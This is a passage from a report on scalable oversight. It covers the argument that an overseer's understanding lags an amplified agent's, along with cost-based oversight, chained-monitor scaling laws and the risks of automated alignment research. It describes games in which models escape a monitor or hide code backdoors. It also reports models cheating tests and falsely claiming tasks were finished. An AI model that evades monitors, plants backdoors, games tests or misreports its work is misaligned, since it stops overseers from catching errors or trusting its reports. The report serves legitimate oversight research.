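Other recent work changes what the judge has to do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes the training reward. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the findings, this helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI systems that disagree work together, instead of competing, to find a simpler point that their disagreement depends on, and a weak judge checks that point.

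Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, with AI judges. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another 2026 study, training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

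## The argument that the gap reopens at each level

Helpers, debates and machine-checked proofs all widen the range of actions an overseer can approve. But Christiano said in part of his reply to Dai that by the time amplification lets the overseer see why action X is good, the agent has also become more capable and can find an action Y that she cannot yet judge. If this happens every time, she forgoes good actions at every round of training.

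At round n, the overseer is a person working with copies of the agent from the round before. Let Fₙ be the good actions that the new agent can find, and Uₙ the good actions whose merits this overseer can establish. The forgone actions are those in Fₙ but not in Uₙ. The argument has four premises:

1. At some round, the agent can find good actions outside U.
2. Amplification enlarges U, so a later overseer can approve many of them.
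3. Training under the better overseer also enlarges F.
4. Some of the new actions in F lie outside the enlarged U.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because F and U can both grow while the difference between them disappears. Christiano expected a difference to remain because gradient descent can teach the agent things that the overseer's questions may not bring out. This is a good reason to demand an argument from anyone who relies on amplification, but it doesn't show that her questions must fail to bring those things out.

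### A numerical example

Suppose we measure an action's difficulty by the number of reasoning steps it takes to see why the action is good. In an invented example, the overseer can follow 10 steps at round 1 and the agent can exploit 12, so the overseer forgoes good actions that take 11 or 12. If each round doubles both numbers, the gap grows from 2 steps to 4 and then to 8. If each round instead doubles the agent's number and triples the overseer's, the overseer overtakes the agent at round 2.

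| Round | Agent's reach | Overseer's reach, doubling | Gap | Overseer's reach, tripling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 30 | none |
| 3 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 90 | none |

Small differences in growth have large effects over many rounds. If the number of steps an overseer can follow grows by a factor of 2.1 each round, she catches up after four more rounds, when she can follow 194 steps and the agent exploits 192. If the factor is 1.9, then after ten more rounds she can follow only half as many steps as the agent exploits.

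It is unclear whether the gap gets worse when both sides double. The overseer always misses the last sixth of the agent's range, but the share of good plans she can approve may shrink if there are many more long plans than short ones. If every extra step doubles the number of good plans, she can approve about a quarter of the agent's good plans at round 1, a sixteenth at round 2 and one in 256 at round 3. How much she loses depends on how much better the long plans are than the best short ones. A grocer's shop might run almost as well on ten-step plans as on 48-step ones, but in chess the player who sees further usually wins.

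A single number also leaves out differences in kind. An overseer who can follow 90 steps may still miss a two-step argument that depends on a pattern she never looked for. U can therefore be much larger than F without containing all of it.

### Where the agent's extra knowledge comes from

Dai noticed that Christiano had earlier described distillation as turning the overseer into a faster but less capable agent. Dai was not sure why the agent should now know things that the overseer did not. If the agent learns only by copying the overseer's answers, it can propose only what she could have proposed, so F lies inside U and the argument fails at premise 1.

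There are two exceptions. First, the overseer may produce her answers by a very large search, and an agent that learns to find the same answers with much less searching must have learned something about them that she never did. Second, an agent may have learned a good deal before the copying starts. Developers train today's language models on an enormous amount of text before any overseer rates or corrects them, so the models begin with facts and patterns that no single person knows.

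Imitation also removes the gap, but unhelpfully, because it makes F smaller and leaves U unchanged. The grocer's agent no longer finds the odd milk order, so she refuses nothing, but she doesn't get the saving either. If a competitor trains its agent on results, that agent can still find the order. The grocer could then see the saving she misses by comparing her agent with the competitor's, but no longer by reading a list of rejected proposals.

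A large gap therefore requires the agent to learn from outcomes or from data that the overseer cannot use equally well. Current training provides both, though unevenly. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The agent can discover methods on these tasks that nobody taught it, but they are also the tasks where the overseer least needs to follow its reasoning, because she can often check the result too. For work that nobody can check this way, developers mostly rely on ratings from people or other AI systems, which teach the agent what raters approve of.

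The gap should therefore be widest where an agent applies what it learned on checkable tasks to work that people find hard to judge. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that training on more and more checkable tasks will produce reliable skill at such work. Writing is a common example of successful transfer, but they point out that people can rate it fairly well, so ordinary feedback may explain the success. If they are right, premise 3 is weakest for the work where it matters most to the argument. On that work, the agent would have fewer good ideas than its general ability suggests, and more that only look good.

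### Delay and permanent loss

In the doubling example, the gap in steps grows every round, but the overseer never has to refuse a good action for more than one round. She cannot follow the agent's 12-step actions at round 1, but at round 2 she can follow up to 20 steps. She then has to refuse 24-step actions, which she can follow at round 3, when her limit rises to 40.

Christiano's X and Y fit this pattern. If his argument is right, some good actions will be beyond what the overseer can follow at any given time, but the overseer could still eventually approve every one of them.

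The wait gets longer if the overseer's abilities grow more slowly than the agent's. An action is permanently lost only if no later overseer can establish its merits. This could happen if there is a limit to how much amplification can improve an overseer, for example because understanding the merits requires a concept that nobody can convey through short questions and answers.

A fixed delay matters most when the action is useful only for a short time. The grocer gains nothing from learning next month why last Thursday's milk order should have been smaller, and a network defence that its owner understands a year late may protect nothing. A new treatment for a disease, however, will still work next year, so the delay loses only a year of its benefits, though that may be a great deal.

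A fixed delay can leave a developer far behind its competitors, depending on how fast resources grow. Suppose two developers' resources both grow by 20% a year, and the cautious one makes every improvement a year after its rival. It then always has 83% of the rival's resources. If resources grow tenfold each year, the same delay leaves it with a tenth. If caution slows growth itself, the cautious developer keeps falling further behind, even at modest growth rates. At 18% a year against 20%, it has about half its rival's resources after 40 years.

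In the same discussion, another commenter suggested that human-level moral reasoning, such as Christiano's own, might be good enough for a safe outcome, so there was little need to amplify the overseer. Christiano answered that the hard part was understanding the situation, for instance whether people still have adequate control over it. He agreed that reasoning at his own level would be fine if nobody else were building AI systems that reason more powerfully, so on his account the lag is a serious problem only if someone else is building them.

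### Informed oversight at every round

If informed oversight holds at round n, the overseer knows everything the agent knows about how good each action is. Uₙ then contains every good action the agent can recognise as good, however fast F grows. If informed oversight holds at every round, the regress never starts.

Christiano told Dai that approval-directed agents would not be competitive by default unless someone solved a problem of this kind. So the regress is a reason to work on informed oversight, and it counts against amplification only to the extent that informed oversight is unachievable.

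The condition has to hold in every round, though. If each round had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that the first 20 would all succeed is about 36%. A failure can also spread, because the agent that learned from a mistaken overseer becomes the next overseer's helper.

Some people find the condition less daunting because the overseer may need to be only slightly smarter than the agent. A commenter on Christiano's essay about approval-directed agents argued that a designer who gives an agent a fixed goal has to be wise enough to choose one that stays right whatever the agent later becomes able to do, while an overseer who approves one action at a time can notice and correct mistakes. People could start with a human overseer and a weaker AI and improve both together. The commenter added that this assumes a solution to informed oversight.

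How much more capable a checker must be than the model it checks seems to depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports how well one language model could detect another's wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, checkers of the same size but from a different family of models did as well as much stronger ones, so having different blind spots was enough. On TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions in their own words, stronger checkers did better because the task required knowledge the first model lacked. A forgone action is more like a trivia question, because the overseer refuses it for lack of knowledge the agent has.

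Christiano has also suggested a way to keep the overseer from falling behind the system it oversees. In a 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, he described a planner and a supervisor that share one neural network and learn from the same experience. Training rewards the planner for plans that people, with the supervisor's help, judge good, and rewards the supervisor for answers about those plans that people judge accurate. Alfour imagined a supervisor that can assess plans extending one day ahead and a planner that suddenly learns to plan years ahead. Christiano asked how the planner had learned this, and why the supervisor had not learned it the same way.

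He fairly challenges premise 4 by asking for a mechanism that enlarges F without enlarging U to match. He had a possible one in mind, since he said he was most concerned about cases where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan that the supervisor does not use in its answers. He thought that training could always settle on a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, and would prefer another kind only if it earned a better score. But people set the score, so a supervisor may score better by telling them what they find convincing, even when sharing a network with the planner gives it access to what the planner knows.

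### Oversight as a question of cost

So far, this report has treated each action as either inside U or outside it. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 amplification experiments, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that this is usually wrong. In the cases he considers central, people could understand any one of an AI's actions if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for people to study them all. AI help then makes each judgement cheaper, or better for the same money.

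The milk order may be a case of this kind. Suppose the grocer could find out about the school closure by spending half a day on the telephone, time worth £60 to her, and the smaller order would save her £20. She is right to refuse the order, even though she could understand the reason for it. If an assistant can find the explanation for £1, she should approve the order.

How carefully an overseer can judge each action also depends on how many judgements the training needs. A developer with £1 million can spend £100 on each of 10,000 judgements or £10,000 on each of 100. Shlegeris therefore wants to know how many examples very capable models will need. If they learn from fewer examples than today's models do, it may be best to make far fewer judgements and spend much more on each. He treats late judgements as a separate problem from too few judgements, because an agent that must wait for approval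 gets less done.

He concedes that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions. If judging an action would take more than the whole project's budget, it makes no difference whether people could understand it in principle. But he expects much of the danger from AI to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. For those, he finds it implausible that a dangerous action would escape notice if the project spent its entire budget on checking it, but very plausible that it would escape a check developers can afford to make routinely.

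On this view, premise 4 holds if the effort needed to judge an agent's best new actions grows faster than AI help reduces it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a pessimistic model in which the supply of AI labour grows with computing power while oversight depends on people's time, so the share of AI work that people can verify tends towards zero. If the amount of work doubled every year and people's checking time stayed the same, the share would fall by a factor of about a thousand in ten years. AI checkers don't solve the problem if they have the same weaknesses as the system they check, because they will make the same mistakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the oversight a company needs minus the oversight it achieves, and leaves open whether automation will widen or narrow it.

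AI companies already face a version of this problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand.

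Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. If nobody can explain a piece, work that depends on it stops until somebody can. This resembles Dai's advice to refuse what one cannot understand, but the auditors test only a sample of the work, and the pause ends once the staff understand the piece. The staff also have to explain a model's behavior only as far as the industry generally understands it, since otherwise they would have to stop nearly everything.

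### Measuring both sides in games

The regress turns on how fast overseers and agents improve relative to each other, and researchers can measure this on particular tasks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which a *Guard* tries to stop a *Houdini* from getting something past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

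1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side an even chance. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The team compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then to rise in a straight line, and to level off once further ability makes no difference. Programs that the models wrote for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The team then used four games that resemble oversight:

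- In *Mafia*, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge (the Guard) chooses between them.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In *Wargames*, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from its company over five simulated months, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

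In *Debate* and *Wargames*, more capable models made better Guards but not noticeably better Houdinis. In *Mafia*, both roles improved with general ability, but the Guards improved faster. The Houdinis improved faster only in *Backdoor Code*. Stronger models there more often produced a working backdoor, but the Guards were just as likely to notice a working backdoor from a stronger model as from a weaker one. On these tasks, overseers mostly gained more from extra ability than their opponents did, the opposite of what one would expect from premise 4.

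A Guard still has to start from behind if the system it oversees is more capable. Engels and colleagues therefore studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins every game. Let Δ be the difference in general rating between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and n the number of equal steps between them. Suppose both skills rise point for point with general ability, and a Guard has an advantage of b points over a Houdini of the same general ability. The chain then succeeds with probability

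(1 + 10^((Δ/n − b)/400))⁻ⁿ.

For a total difference of 400 points, this formula gives the following results.

| Steps in the chain | No advantage (b = 0) | b = 400 | b = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

More steps make each game easier for the Guard but also give it more chances to lose. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, it does best to face the final Houdini directly. When the game strongly favours Guards, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the difference in points. This is about 2.3 steps for a difference of 400 points and 8.6 for 1,500. Amplifying in small steps therefore helps only if judging is already easier than deceiving at equal ability.

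The team then estimated the chance of success in the four games, using the measured ratings and the best number of steps for each. At a difference of 400 points, the chance was highest in *Debate*, at 51.7%, followed by *Mafia* at 13.5%, *Backdoor Code* at 10.0% and *Wargames* at 9.4%. The figure for *Debate* is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Larger differences lowered the chances further. In *Mafia*, *Debate* and *Wargames*, the best number of steps rose with the difference in ability. In *Backdoor Code*, two steps were best over a middle range and one step was best beyond it, where the Houdinis' faster improvement had given them the advantage.

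These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so a difference of 400 is larger than any the team observed. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the observed range and that the steps do not affect one another. The team tested only single steps, using models prompted to deceive.

The games also provide little evidence about forgone actions, because they mainly reward a Guard for stopping bad ones. In *Backdoor Code*, a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, but an overseer who did the same would refuse every good program. Two Guards that each caught 90% of the backdoors would earn the same rating even if one approved 95% of honest programs and the other approved 20%. A judge in *Debate* does lose by rejecting a right answer. But she has to choose one of two answers, so she cannot turn down a good proposal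 because she doesn't understand it.

To measure forgone actions, researchers would need proposals they already know are good, including some that are good for reasons the overseer will find hard to see. They could record the share that the overseer refuses, then improve both the agent and the overseer and repeat the test with the new agent's proposals. If premise 4 is true, the share refused will not fall to zero. Bowkis and colleagues suggest suitable tasks for such a test, ones that experts can judge easily but other people cannot, so the experts' verdicts can serve as the right answers.

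### AI systems that do alignment research

The gap may matter most when the work being judged is alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which people use one generation of AI, Agent N, to help align the next, Agent N + 1. The research ends in an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that Agent N + 1 is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. If that probability is high enough, people put Agent N + 1 to work on its successor. As in amplification, the hope is that if the steps are small, the problem at each round stays within the current agent's ability.

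The paper is about research that looks convincing but is wrong. It sets aside cases where Agent N sabotages the work, or where it finds no solution and people know it. Many research tasks have clear tests of success, such as proving a theorem or getting an experiment to run. Others depend on judgement, and even experts make systematic mistakes on some of them. One such task is deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a strong one. Nobody can check the answer by releasing a possibly dangerous AI to see what it does.

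Human researchers make mistakes of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as saving a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Many current errors are easy to catch, but they are not rare. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

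Splitting the assessment into smaller questions helps if each is easier than the original, but it may not be enough, because some will still need difficult judgements. The answers are also hard to combine because they are not independent. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that Agent N + 1 is safe, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. If they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing, the risk is about 5%. That is some fifty times higher, even though none of the ten contains a mistake. The paper finds that existing oversight methods, including amplification and debate, have no satisfactory way to handle this.

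In most sciences such errors do limited harm because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and then special relativity persuaded them otherwise. But if a safety assessment is mistaken, people may release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the error.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some sound methods for aligning very capable AI may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. If people refuse such a method, they give up an action that is good for reasons they do not understand. The usual remedy is to wait for a better overseer, but that may not be possible here, because an overseer who could follow the argument would need help from Agent N + 1, and the argument is supposed to settle whether Agent N + 1 can be trusted. Agent N would have to find a simpler argument,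 or people would have to learn enough to follow the existing one.
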